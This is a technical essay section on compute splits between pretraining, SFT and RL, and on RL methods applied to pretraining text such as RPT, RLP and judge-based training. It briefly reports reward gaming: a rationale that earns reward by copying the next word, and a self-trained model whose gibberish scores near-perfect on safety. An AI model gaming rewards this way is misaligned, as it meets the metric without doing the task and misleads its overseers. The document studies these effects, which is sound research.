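If a model has probability P of getting each decision right, its chance of getting 12 in a row right is 28% when P is 0.9 but only one in 4,096 when P is 0.5. In a mathematical model of training, RL therefore starts with a long plateau and then improves quickly. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives feedback on every decision, so doing some SFT first shortens the plateau. The same pattern appeared when a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model was trained on grade-school maths. Without SFT, its reward stayed near zero early in RL.

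Even AlphaProof, the mathematical system that Silver and Sutton cite as a sign of the new era, started from human work. It first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more through RL with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. For language models, the practical question is how much of the compute budget should go to imitating human work before RL begins.

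### A chess version of the pipeline

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this trade-off in chess, where small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move. They copied the usual language-model pipeline:

1. In pretraining, models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters learned to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess. Each move takes four tokens, the vocabulary has only 81, and the longest runs used about 52 billion tokens.
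2. In SFT, the models learned from 33,000 puzzles with synthetic reasoning traces. A pretrained model proposed several ways the game might continue, and the researchers wrote these out one after another as the reasoning. A verifier such as the chess engine Stockfish then chose the best continuation as the answer.
3. In RL, the models practised on about 62,000 puzzles using GRPO, with eight attempts per puzzle. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

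The researchers took models of four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), stopped pretraining at different points and ran RL from each. This gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. They counted RL at 10N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters, instead of the usual 8N, because their KL penalty also requires running a reference model.

At small total budgets, the highest-scoring split put nearly all the compute into pretraining, because RL gained too little from a weak starting model. RL's best share grew with the budget, rising from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

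Part of that rise probably comes from holding the model's size fixed. A very small network can learn only a limited amount from more human games, so RL eventually becomes the better use of compute. A developer with a bigger budget would normally train a bigger model as well.

The result also depends on the measure, and those shares are for pass@1. On pass@16, RL helped the smallest model, but the larger models' scores stayed nearly flat or fell slightly, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. A developer whose users can test 16 candidate programs might therefore want a different split from one whose users see a single answer.

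### The joint scaling law

Shen and colleagues summarized their results in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the model's pass@1 after RL, measured on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. L is its pretraining loss on human games it has not seen, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C_RL is the RL compute. C_ref is a fixed reference compute of 10²⁰ FLOP.

The first term, f(L), is the score the model should reach with exactly the reference amount of RL, since the bracket is then zero. The fitted curve is approximately

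f(L) = 0.031 + 130 · e^(−12.85 L)

It gives a score of 14% for a loss of 0.55, 24% for 0.50 and 43% for 0.45. Small improvements in prediction can therefore lead to much higher scores after RL.

In the second term, g(N, T) is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and it rises with both the number of pretraining tokens and the size of the model. When the researchers refitted the law with one model size left out each time, ten times as many pretraining tokens raised this gain by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, and a model ten times as large raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points. More pretraining therefore raises the model's score at a given amount of RL and also increases how much the model improves with further RL.

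Pretraining loss tracks the fitted score after RL very closely, and models with lower loss tend to score higher. The rank correlation is −0.93 when C_ref is set at 10¹⁶ FLOP and −0.99 at 10²⁰, where ranking the models by loss gives almost the same order as ranking them by score. The rate of improvement, g, is harder to predict, and its correlation with the logarithm of the token count is 0.84.

To test the law, the researchers predicted each run from the other 35. The typical error was 1.9 percentage points. When they predicted the runs of the 680-million-parameter model using only runs of smaller models, the error rose to 4.8 points, so predictions for even larger models may also be less accurate.

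They then combined the law with a standard formula for predicting pretraining loss from N and T, and searched for the best split at each budget, this time letting the model grow with the budget. The best RL share was about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model first became the best choice, and about 28% where a 680-million-parameter model did. This is a much gentler rise than from 5% to 32%. Splits close to the best one score almost the same, so I trust the direction of the trend more than the percentages.

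These are shares of FLOP, but developers pay for chip time, and an RL FLOP usually takes more of it than a pretraining FLOP. If an RL FLOP costs three times as much, the same spending on RL buys a third as many FLOP, and log₁₀ C_RL falls by 0.48. This lowers the predicted score of every split by a similar amount, so the best share of *spending* would stay at roughly 20–28%, while RL's share of FLOP would drop to around 10%.

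RL's best share does not always rise with the budget. Patel and colleagues calculated the best split across all three stages in a mathematical model where pretraining finds the useful features of the data, and SFT and RL then train a simple classifier on them. Pretraining received the largest share. RL's share first rose with the budget and then fell, because longer SFT let the subsequent RL reach a higher final accuracy. Shen and colleagues used a single SFT recipe throughout, so their search could not move compute from RL to SFT. However, Patel and colleagues' model uses single-layer networks and leaves out the cost of collecting good example answers. Including that cost would make SFT less attractive. Noisier examples also shifted their best split towards RL.

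### What RL did to easy and hard moves

Shen and colleagues also used chess to examine what the RL compute achieved. A position has a limited number of legal moves, so they could calculate the probability of each one before and after RL. They did this for a 50-million-parameter model, averaging over 128 reasoning traces per puzzle.

If RL only sharpened the model's preferences, each move's new probability would be proportional to its old probability raised to some power α above 1. With α = 2, for example, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would become 78%, 20% and 2%. After 750 steps of RL, the best single value of α was 1.35, but it accounted for only 17% of the change in the model's move probabilities. RL had affected different positions in different ways:

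| Effect of RL | Definition | Where it was common |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a correct move | The move was already in the model's top three and became more probable | Easy puzzles |
| Finding a correct move | The move had a probability below 5% and entered the top three | Hard puzzles |
| Strengthening a wrong move | The correct move stayed outside the top three and the model's favourite wrong move became more probable | Hard puzzles |

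In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. SFT spread the probability over many moves. RL then made the correct move the most probable, although another wrong move kept a substantial share.

These results help explain why pass@16 barely improved. RL helped the model solve some hard puzzles but made it more confident in its mistakes on others, so the gains and losses partly cancelled out. The change in the model's reasoning was also limited, since it considered more candidate moves but did not look further ahead.

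The second row of the table is weaker evidence of new ability than it may seem. A model that gives the right move a probability of 4% has a 48% chance of choosing it at least once in 16 attempts. Some of the moves that RL "found" were therefore already within reach in Yue and colleagues' sense, while others had probabilities far below 4% and were practically out of reach.

### From chess to frontier budgets

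A puzzle score cannot exceed 100%, but the joint law adds the same number of points for every tenfold increase in RL compute, without limit. Shen and colleagues intended it only as a local approximation to the S-shaped curve from the ScaleRL experiments. At any point on that curve, the gain per tenfold increase in compute is

γ · ln 10 · (R − R₀)(A − R) / (A − R₀)

where R₀ is the score before RL, A is the ceiling and γ sets the steepness. The gain is largest halfway up and shrinks to nothing as R approaches A. Take a model that starts at 10%, has a ceiling of 60% and is now halfway between them, with γ = 1 (all invented numbers):

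| Further increase in RL compute | Straight line | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 35% |
| 10 times | 64% | 55% |
| 100 times | 93% | 60% |
| 1,000 times | 121% | 60% |

The straight line is a fair guide for less than a tenfold increase in RL compute. RL at the scale of the largest training runs, around 10²⁶ FLOP, would be six tenfold increases beyond C_ref. In the researchers' fit, pretraining loss never falls below 0.412, regardless of data or model size, so f(L) is at most 68%. If g were above about 5 points, a model at that minimum loss would score over 100% with 10²⁶ FLOP of RL. Shen and colleagues therefore forecast only within the range of compute they measured.

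The shape of the curve affects the best split as well as the score. On the straight line, each tenfold increase in RL compute raises the score by the same amount, so RL looks increasingly attractive as pretraining loss nears its minimum. On the S-shaped curve, a model close to its ceiling gains almost nothing from more RL, and compute is better used to raise the ceiling.

Pretraining seems to be one way to raise the ceiling on RL performance. In the chess study, only the 20-million-parameter runs were long enough to estimate a ceiling, which ranged from 12% to 47% across ten runs. Models with lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings, and loss explained 90% of the variation. New, harder tasks also keep RL useful, but the study used a fixed set of puzzles, so it could not test this.

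Chess also differs from language in that it needs little general knowledge and has an exact reward, which could change the numbers. To check the law outside chess, the researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on mostly mathematical text and saved 14 versions of it between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They then gave each version the same SFT and RL on maths problems. As in chess, lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL, and the versions with more pretraining improved faster. This supports both terms of the law. But the experiment used only one model size and didn't search for the best split, so it doesn't show whether RL's share should rise with the budget.

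### When more pretraining stops helping

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) found that the gains from more pretraining level off at about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, although the joint law might suggest that a developer can never pretrain a model too much. They trained more than 100 models with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters, using different combinations of pretraining, continued pretraining, SFT and RL. The 1-billion-parameter model's average on general language tests rose from about 46% after 20 billion tokens to 52% after 80 billion, but by less than another point after 160 billion.

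SFT and RL did not change this picture much. Maths scores barely improved once pretraining passed 80 billion tokens, and some scores on other kinds of reasoning fell after 160 billion. Comparing the two sizes shows what had run out:

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining compute (relative) | Maths accuracy after SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 1 | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 2 | 17.5% |
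| 1 billion | 320 billion | 4 | 20.1% |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 4 | 15.7% |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 8 | 27.8% |

Quadrupling the text for the small model added about two points. The larger model did worse than the small one at equal compute, but far better once it had enough text. The small model's saturation is therefore a reason to stop adding text to a small model, but a much weaker reason to move the whole budget from pretraining to RL.

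Shen and colleagues see no conflict with their law, because the score after RL should rise more and more slowly if pretraining loss falls more and more slowly. This explains the plateau, but not the reasoning scores that fell.

In *EvoLM*, Qi and colleagues also found a limit to RL when they trained repeatedly on the same 100,000 problems. Single-answer accuracy peaked after 8 to 16 passes through the problems, while pass@16 dropped markedly after four.

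The choice of text mattered more than the amount. Without continued pretraining, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 6% on grade-school maths after SFT. With continued pretraining on 42 billion tokens of mathematical text and 8 billion of general text, it scored 21%. The general text helped the model retain what it had learned earlier, and the same total amount of purely mathematical text gave 19%. Continued pretraining also affected whether RL helped. Without it, the model did worse after RL than after SFT alone on several measures, including pass@16, and RL tended to help more as the model saw more mathematical text.

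The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a similar link in a larger model. Cursor gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model three different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by the same small round of SFT and an identical RL run. The lower the model's loss on Cursor's own code before RL, the higher its reward after a fixed number of RL steps. The pattern from chess therefore holds for a model hundreds of times larger than most of those in the chess study, and for coding, a task that developers sell models for. Testing only three amounts of pretraining cannot show where the benefit levels off, or whether the same compute would have achieved more as extra RL.

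Unlike the chess models, Composer 2 improved both its average score and its best score over several attempts throughout RL. One possible reason is that Cursor never trained on the same prompt twice. The chess runs used 256 puzzles per step for 1,000 to 5,000 steps, so each model went through its puzzles roughly 4 to 20 times. If repetition causes part of the narrowing, a developer with a large supply of fresh tasks has less reason to put compute into pretraining to protect pass@16.

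### Why each stage keeps a minimum share

Pretraining and RL each teach some things that the other cannot, so the best split gives each at least some minimum share of the budget. If they taught exactly the same abilities and the returns to one diminished faster, the best split would shift towards the other as budgets grew, until it took nearly everything.

Pretraining needs at least enough of the budget to give the model knowledge and basic skills. In controlled experiments by Zhang and colleagues, very simple problems from a new setting gave RL enough to build on, as long as they made up about 1% of the pretraining data. This suggests that the minimum depends more on the range of material the text covers than on the number of tokens.

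The case for spending on RL comes from skills that hardly appear in human writing. For example, when Composer 2 works on a long task, it summarizes its progress and continues from the summary. Existing documents don't show what this model needs in a summary to finish its work. During RL training, the final reward applied to the summaries as well as the code, so summaries that lost important details became less probable.

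The best split for an ability that both stages improve can therefore be wrong for a whole product. A developer might find that giving RL 5% of compute produces the best results on maths questions, but still use most of its compute for RL because its customers want agents that can work for hours. The limited supply of good text also favours putting more compute into RL, since extra pretraining compute eventually has to go into larger models or repeated data.

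The argument doesn't establish the minimum for either stage, and these minimums probably differ between developers. Devoting a very large share to later training makes sense for Cursor, which sells a programming agent built on Moonshot's base model, but a company building a general-purpose model from scratch must also spend compute on giving it broad knowledge. The wide range of RL shares that companies report may reflect such differences as much as any disagreement about what works best.

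## Can reinforcement learning be used during pretraining itself?

Good text for pretraining and well-made tasks for RL are both limited. Several research groups have tried to ease these shortages by running RL on the kind of text used for pretraining.

Text can supply the reward because a prediction can be checked against what the document says next. The training program cuts a document off and shows the model the beginning. The model writes some reasoning and then predicts what comes next. If the prediction is good, training reinforces the reasoning that led to it. In principle this works for a news story as well as for a maths solution, and nobody has to write a question. The model may also learn more from each document. Textbooks often give the next line of a derivation without explaining how the author found it, and a model that has to predict that line may learn to work out the missing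 steps.

In a forerunner, *Quiet-STaR* (2024), Eric Zelikman and colleagues rewarded a language model for writing rationales that helped it predict the text. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), who developed a later method, point out that the model can earn this reward without reasoning, by putting the next word into the rationale.

### Reinforcement Pre-Training

Dong and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft Research, published Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT) in June 2025. It turns next-token prediction into a task with a right or wrong answer:

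1. The training program picks a position in a text and gives the model everything before it.
2. The model makes eight separate attempts. Each consists of a chain of thought and a predicted continuation.
3. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the prediction is exactly right, and 0 otherwise.
4. GRPO makes the successful attempts more probable.

If x is the real continuation, y the prediction and l the length of y in bytes, the reward is

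r = 1 if y = x[1:l] and l falls at the end of a token, otherwise 0

In one of the paper's examples, the text "Electric force grows with charge" continues with "size and decreases with distance squared". Predicting either "size" or "size and" would earn a reward of 1, while "magnitude" would earn nothing, although it fits just as well.

The starting model was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. The training text came from 4,428 competition maths problems and their solutions. Most tokens in such text are easy to guess, so the team used a small model to find positions where the next token was uncertain, and trained only on those. The main run had 1,000 steps with 256 positions each.

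On solutions kept out of training, the model predicted the next token with this accuracy:

| Model | Easy positions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RPT, predicting directly | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Before RPT, reasoning first | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| After RPT, reasoning first | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

Before RPT, reasoning made the model's predictions far less accurate, probably because it had never done this unusual task. Better-worded prompts only raised its accuracy from about 3% to 6%. Most of the improvement from RPT therefore only brought the reasoning model up to the accuracy of direct prediction. It finished three to four percentage points above direct prediction, with up to 8,192 tokens allowed for each prediction.

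RPT also helped a little on ordinary tests. With reasoning allowed both before and after RPT, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 36.1% to 39.0% on the graduate-level SuperGPQA. In Dong and colleagues' results, the RPT model scored 14.6 points higher on MMLU-Pro than a model with 32 billion parameters, though they also report this lead as about 22 points. The larger model had to answer without reasoning.

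### RLP: rewarding a better forecast

RPT gives no credit to a thought that makes the right token more likely but doesn't lead to an exact match. In October 2025, a team at Nvidia replaced the right-or-wrong reward with a continuous one. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, define it as

r(c) = log p(x | context, c) − log p̄(x | context)

Here c is the thought, x is the token that actually comes next, and p is the model's forecast after writing the thought. p̄ is the forecast of a baseline, a copy of the model that predicts the same token without the thought. After each training step, the baseline moves 0.1% of the way towards the current model. It updates slowly because a frozen copy would soon be too easy to beat, and a fully up-to-date one would push the rewards towards zero.

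Suppose a text reads "A train covers 180 km in 2.5 hours, so its average speed in km/h is", and the next token is "72". The baseline gives "72" a probability of 0.10, and the model samples four thoughts (all numbers invented):

| Thought | Probability of "72" afterwards | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides 180 by 2.5 correctly | 0.80 | ln(0.80/0.10) = +2.08 | +2.38 |
| Notes that the speed must be below 100 | 0.20 | ln(0.20/0.10) = +0.69 | +0.54 |
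| Repeats the question | 0.10 | ln(0.10/0.10) = 0 | −0.39 |
| Divides wrongly and gets 75 | 0.02 | ln(0.02/0.10) = −1.61 | −2.53 |

The mean reward is 0.29. RLP subtracts this mean from each thought's reward and multiplies the result by 4/3 to correct for the thought's own effect on the mean. It then raises the probability of the first two thoughts and lowers that of the others. RLP updates the model only through the thought tokens and has no ordinary next-token loss.

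If every thought makes the forecast worse, the least harmful one still gets a positive advantage. Hatamizadeh and colleagues show that this is sound, because moving probability from worse thoughts to better ones raises the average reward even when every reward is negative.

In RLP, the expected reward provably equals the amount by which the thought lowers the cross-entropy loss relative to the baseline. RLP therefore trains the model to reduce the same loss as ordinary pretraining, but by a different method, which matters for whether it counts as a change of objective.

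The weakness of *Quiet-STaR* seems to apply here too. A thought that consisted only of "72" could score as well as the correct division. The reward doesn't favour reasoning over a lucky guess, although, as Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue, a confident wrong guess does lower it. More reassuringly, they read 50 randomly chosen thoughts and found them relevant and well formed. In one, written partway through a news story about a school ornament competition, the model predicted that the next sentence would explain what the winning classes would receive.

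The main experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on documents totalling 1 billion tokens. Its average over eight maths and science benchmarks rose from 30.3% to 36.0%. The 19% improvement in the paper's abstract is this 5.7 percentage-point gain divided by the starting score. A model trained on the same text with next-token prediction reached 30.9%.

Long thoughts were essential. When thoughts were limited to 64 tokens, the average score on a similar set of tests fell to 11.5%, far below the untrained model's 34.0%. The score reached 38.9% with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 42.2% with 2,048, but higher limits brought no further improvement. The number of thoughts per position mattered much less, with four giving 41.4% and sixteen giving 42.2%.

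### Predicting a whole sentence

A single token is a small target, and its exact wording is often arbitrary. Tencent researchers made the target a sentence and let a second language model judge whether the prediction had the right meaning. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, used two tasks. In one, the model reads the beginning of a text and predicts the next sentence. In the other, it also sees the sentence after the gap and fills in the missing one. The reward is

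r = 1 if the judge finds that the prediction means the same as the start of the real continuation, otherwise 0

and training maximizes

J = E[r on the next sentence] + λ · E[r on the missing sentence]

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the second task.

At first, the judge compared the model's prediction with exactly one sentence. This worked badly because sentences ranged from a single formula to a whole solution, so the model often predicted more than one sentence. Li and colleagues then showed the judge several sentences and accepted any prediction that matched the beginning of that passage. Under this rule, the model wrote longer answers and did better at maths.

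The experiments began with Qwen3 and Llama base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. These couldn't follow the instructions well enough at first, so the team gave them a round of SFT. The RL data included Wikipedia, scientific papers and online conversations, as well as selected maths questions with answers. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the results were:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After RL on text |
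|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.8% | 80.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 59.7% | 64.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 31.3% | 39.4% |
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 20.6% | 27.2% |
| AIME 2024, pass@8 | 40.3% | 45.3% |

Applying RL with verifiable rewards to the same SFT model gave 27.6% on AIME, almost the same as RL on text. Doing both gave 29.9%. These results are less surprising because the text included selected maths questions, so part of it resembled an ordinary RL dataset.

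Some of the other gains may come from following the test format better. The Llama model rose from 16.7% to 28.3% on GPQA-Diamond, where random guessing among the four options would score 25%. To score below that, the model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

### Starting models and coverage

All three methods have "pretraining" in their names, but in their main experiments they start from models that have already been through it. The word describes the text more than the stage of training:

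| Method | Starting model | Positions with a reward | Attempts at each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPT | A model already trained on R1's reasoning | About 256,000 | 8, up to 8,192 tokens each |
| RLP (200-step runs) | Base models, mainly Qwen3-1.7B-Base | About 102,000 | 16, up to 2,048 tokens each |
| RL on Pre-Training Data | Base models after SFT | 512 per training step | 8, up to 8,192 tokens each |

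RPT's results are the hardest to interpret because the starting model could already reason at length. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test the method on an ordinary base model and on text other than maths. Nvidia's team did test RPT on a base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to compare it with RLP. With the same maths text, RPT averaged 41.7% and RLP 43.4%. Both scored well above the base model, so RPT doesn't seem to need a starting model that can already reason at length.

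RLP rewards very few tokens in practice. Its reward can apply to every token, which Hatamizadeh and colleagues present as an advantage, but they applied it to one random token per document. A run on 170 million tokens of text had 200 steps of 512 documents each, so it rewarded 102,400 tokens. Qwen3's original pretraining covered more than 30 trillion tokens.

Applying RL to every pretraining token would take an impractical amount of compute. With 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, the model may generate 32,768 tokens to learn from one token of text. A token takes about a third more FLOP in RL than in pretraining, so at the maximum length, each rewarded token takes about 44,000 times as much compute as an ordinary one.

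Rewarding one token in a 2,000-token document would still take about 22 times as much compute as ordinary training on the whole document. Using RLP on one document in a hundred would add roughly 22% to pretraining compute. That increase is feasible, but using RLP this way is closer to adding an RL stage than to replacing next-token prediction.

### Do the comparisons match compute?

A fair comparison between RL and next-token prediction has to match compute as well as text. Li and colleagues have no baseline that continues next-token prediction on the same text, so their gains could come from the text, the extra compute or the RL. RPT has such a baseline, but it matches only the text. Further next-token prediction on the maths solutions cut the starting model's score on a set of reasoning problems from 51.2% to 10.7%, while RPT raised it to 56.3%. The drop is probably weak evidence about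 how well next-token prediction works for pretraining, because the solutions contain no long reasoning and training on them would teach a reasoning model to stop reasoning.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues made the most careful comparison. They counted all the tokens that RLP processed in its 16 attempts per document, and gave a baseline the same number of tokens of fresh text:

| Further training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Text | Average score |
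|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.2% |
| Next-token prediction | 170 million tokens | 35.0% |
| Next-token prediction | 6 billion tokens | 38.0% |
| RLP | 170 million tokens | 43.4% |

RLP scored 5.3 points higher than a baseline trained on 35 times as much text. (An appendix passage gives the lead as 7.8 points, but it uses a different baseline's score.) The team considers the compute match generous to the baseline, because generating a token takes only a third of the FLOP of training on one. But this argument leaves out the compute RLP uses to train on the thoughts after generating them.

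The timing figures suggest the opposite. On the same chips, an RLP step took 2.25 times as long as an SFT step with the same number of examples. That is hard to reconcile with 35 times the computation unless the thoughts were much shorter than the limit, in which case the baseline received more compute than RLP. A moderate error in either direction wouldn't change the result much, since increasing the baseline's training from 170 million to 6 billion tokens raised its score by only three points.

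The baseline's settings are a bigger concern. Its learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, was at most 10⁻⁶, and each update used 6 million tokens. The smaller baseline therefore received only about 28 small updates, and the larger one about 1,000. RLP used the same learning rate, but that value is common for RL and very low for pretraining. A better-tuned baseline might have narrowed the gap.

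The lead also shrank once the models went through the usual post-training. The second model in this comparison is Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2. The team took a version of it that had seen 19.8 trillion tokens and applied RLP to 250 million more, while the baseline continued next-token prediction to 20 trillion:

| Model | Baseline before post-training | RLP before | Baseline after | RLP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
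| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.9% | 36.0% | 39.9% | 42.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | 42.8% | 61.3% | 65.3% | 68.1% |

The lead shrank after post-training, from 5.2 points to 2.6 for Qwen and from 18.5 to 2.8 for Nemotron, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues write that the gains "compound" with it. Much of the early lead must have come from skills that models learn in post-training anyway, such as reasoning before answering a question. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, the Nemotron baseline started at 25%, the score expected from guessing.

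A lead of nearly three points is still a good result for Nemotron, because the baseline had 200 billion extra tokens of pretraining, which took far more compute than RLP did. But the post-training was small by current standards, with one pass through 7,500 maths problems in the RL stage. A longer RL stage might reduce the lead further.

### How early can RL begin?

These experiments mostly add RL at the end of pretraining. Nvidia's team also tried RLP on a version of Nemotron that had seen only 4 trillion of its 20 trillion tokens. Its maths average rose from 21.9% to 50.1%, while its MMLU score rose only from 11.6% to 13.1%. Both MMLU scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so they mostly show that the model couldn't yet handle the test.

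A Harvard team looked at far earlier stages, with ordinary RL on maths problems instead of a new reward. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. From each copy, they ran these kinds of training:

- RL alone, with a reward for the correct final answer
- SFT on one worked solution per problem
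- SFT on all the available solutions, about 23 per problem
- RL after either kind of SFT

The results first appeared in February 2026, and a fuller version of the paper followed in June. The main test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. RL already helped after 4 billion pretraining tokens, about a fifth of the usual rule of thumb for a model of this size. Pass@1 rose from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@8 and pass@32 also rose. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone, without any worked solutions, did better than SFT on one solution and about as well as SFT followed by RL.

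The comparison depends on how many solutions SFT can use. With all 23 solutions per problem, SFT had higher pass@8 and pass@32 than RL alone, and SFT followed by RL had the best pass@1. Bansal and colleagues consider one solution per problem more realistic because good solutions are expensive. That is reasonable when people have to write the solutions, but a developer with a strong older model can generate many cheaply. The 23-solution comparison, which is less favourable to RL, may therefore be the relevant one for large companies.

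Very early RL was also unreliable. According to *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), the blog post that accompanied the February version, RL on copies of the model taken between 4 and 10 billion tokens into pretraining brought large gains in some runs and none in others, even when only the random seed differed. The team ran four seeds for these early copies and reported the best, so a developer should not expect a typical run to match the rise from 2% to 18%. The successful and unsuccessful runs had almost identical rewards during training, so a developer would need separate test problems to tell them apart.

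Harder problems needed more preparation. On MATH, a set of competition problems, RL improved every copy of the model but never caught up with SFT. The team tried two remedies:

| Change to pretraining | Effect on RL for MATH |
|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters instead of 1 billion | Higher scores before and after RL, but no larger gain from RL |
| 10 billion more tokens, mostly maths and reasoning | Much larger gain from RL, which then matched SFT |

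This agrees with the small-scale experiments of Zhang and colleagues, where RL worked only if pretraining had covered the basics of a subject. The early start on GSM8K may also depend on the pretraining mix, because high-quality maths made up 20% of the text, much more than in a typical web-scale corpus. The copy at 4 billion tokens had therefore probably been trained on about 800 million tokens of maths.

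More attempts per problem didn't make up for a weak starting model. The team compared 5 and 64 attempts, including on problems the model rarely solved. Both led to similar final scores, and 5 attempts used less compute early in training.

### Expansion, sharpening and mixed training

The experiments also give evidence on whether RL adds abilities. When RL followed SFT, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell slightly, the same narrowing that Yue and colleagues had found. Both rose when RL started directly from a pretraining checkpoint. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the narrowing comes from SFT, not from RL itself. They suggest that after SFT the model has already seen solutions to the same problems, so RL only refines them.

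That conclusion is probably too broad. Cheng and colleagues ran RL on a Qwen base model without SFT first, and its pass@1024 in mathematics usually fell. Qwen's pretraining may have included many worked solutions, which would have had an effect similar to SFT's. The two studies also measured different things. A model that solves 2% of problems has a lot of room to improve at 32 attempts, and the Harvard team didn't test hundreds of attempts, where narrowing often appears.

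SFT lowered the average score on six benchmarks outside maths by 4 to 8 points, while RL alone left it nearly unchanged. The team then combined the two methods by applying the average of an RL update and an SFT update at each step. Among the recipes with one solution per problem, this combination gave the highest pass@32 at every stage of pretraining, and it kept abilities outside maths intact. Its pass@1 was lower than that of RL or SFT alone, so it is better suited to a model that will be trained further than to one that is ready for release.

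These runs show that a partly pretrained model can learn from RL, but none of them returned to pretraining afterward. A developer would also need to know whether the gains last through the rest of pretraining and whether early RL saves compute overall.

### Training from scratch with a judge

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta have since used a reward from the first step of pretraining, in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026). They split each document into a beginning and the next 128 tokens. A finished model rewrites those 128 tokens, for example to make an unsafe passage safe, and the model in training writes its own version. A judge, also a finished model, then chooses the best version.

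The team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from random parameters in four ways. They measured how often the judge preferred its text to that of an existing Llama model of the same size, and how often its text was safe:

| Training target | Preferred to Llama, ordinary text | Preferred to Llama, unsafe text | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 1.3% | 2.4% | 85.2 |
| Rewritten text | 1.6% | 2.4% | 96.7 |
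| Judge's choice of original or rewrite | 5.3% | 25.8% | 96.4 |
| Judge's choice of model's own text or rewrite | 32.4% | 12.1% | 97.5 |

The judge clearly improved the quality of the text, but the rewrites alone account for nearly all the gain in safety. The runs were also very short, with 21,000 steps of 256 passages each covering about 690 million target tokens. Even the best model usually lost to the existing Llama.

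This is a mild form of RL in which the model trains by ordinary next-token prediction on whichever candidate the judge picks. Early in training, the judge usually picks the rewrite because the new model's own text is poor. As the model improves, the judge picks its text more often. The method needs a strong finished model before it can start, so it passes on abilities that an earlier round of training produced.

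The judge is essential once the model learns from its own text. In one test, Tan and colleagues continued training the existing Llama model on its own output without a judge. The model ended up writing meaningless strings of words and symbols, which received a nearly perfect safety score of 99.5.

Further training of the existing model worked much better with a judge and 16 attempts per passage. The resulting model's text beat the original model's 86.3% of the time, though the same judge, with the same instructions, provided both the training reward and this comparison. The average score on standard benchmarks, which don't depend on the judge, rose from 47.6% to 50.8%.

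Other recent work changes different parts of the recipe:

- *LoopRPT* (2026) adapts RPT to looped models, which reason by running the same layers several times instead of writing out their thoughts.
- *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) rewards or penalizes an answer without the question in view, and reports that penalizing wrong reasoning works especially well as preparation for standard RL. It calls this "pre-train space", a name that refers to the probability it adjusts.
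- *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) leaves out the thoughts altogether. It treats next-token prediction as a form of RL and changes how strongly the loss rewards the correct token and suppresses the others, which avoids the cost of rollouts.

### Use by frontier developers

No frontier developer appears to have reported using any of these methods at full scale. The recent technical reports from DeepSeek and Cursor describe RL as a stage after pretraining. This is weak evidence about the industry, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how they pretrain their models. The research on these methods comes from Microsoft, Nvidia, Tencent and Meta, so large companies are at least interested.

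The compute required is one likely obstacle. Tan and colleagues accept that their method is slower than next-token prediction, especially when the model generates its own text. They argue that it could still be the better choice in the long run, once developers have more compute than good text to use it on.

Developers can also put reasoning into pretraining more cheaply by having a strong model write the missing thoughts into existing documents, then training on the result with ordinary next-token prediction. Tan and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B, then applied RL on text, followed by standard RL on maths problems. The full sequence averaged 38% on five reasoning benchmarks, compared with 12% for standard RL alone. Part of that gain comes from distillation, since a 120-billion-parameter model wrote the thoughts, and training on the expanded text brought a large improvement before any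 RL.

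## What does "the objective stayed fixed" mean once training is mixed?

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 to predict the next token, and DeepSeek pretrained V4, released in April 2026, in much the same way, so one can say that the training objective of language models has stayed fixed. People usually say this to support a broader claim that some layers of AI development last for years while individual models last a few months. The claim about the objective is hard to assess because RL and next-token prediction share much of their mathematics, and because developers now combine them so closely that a finished model has no single objective.

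### RL as weighted prediction

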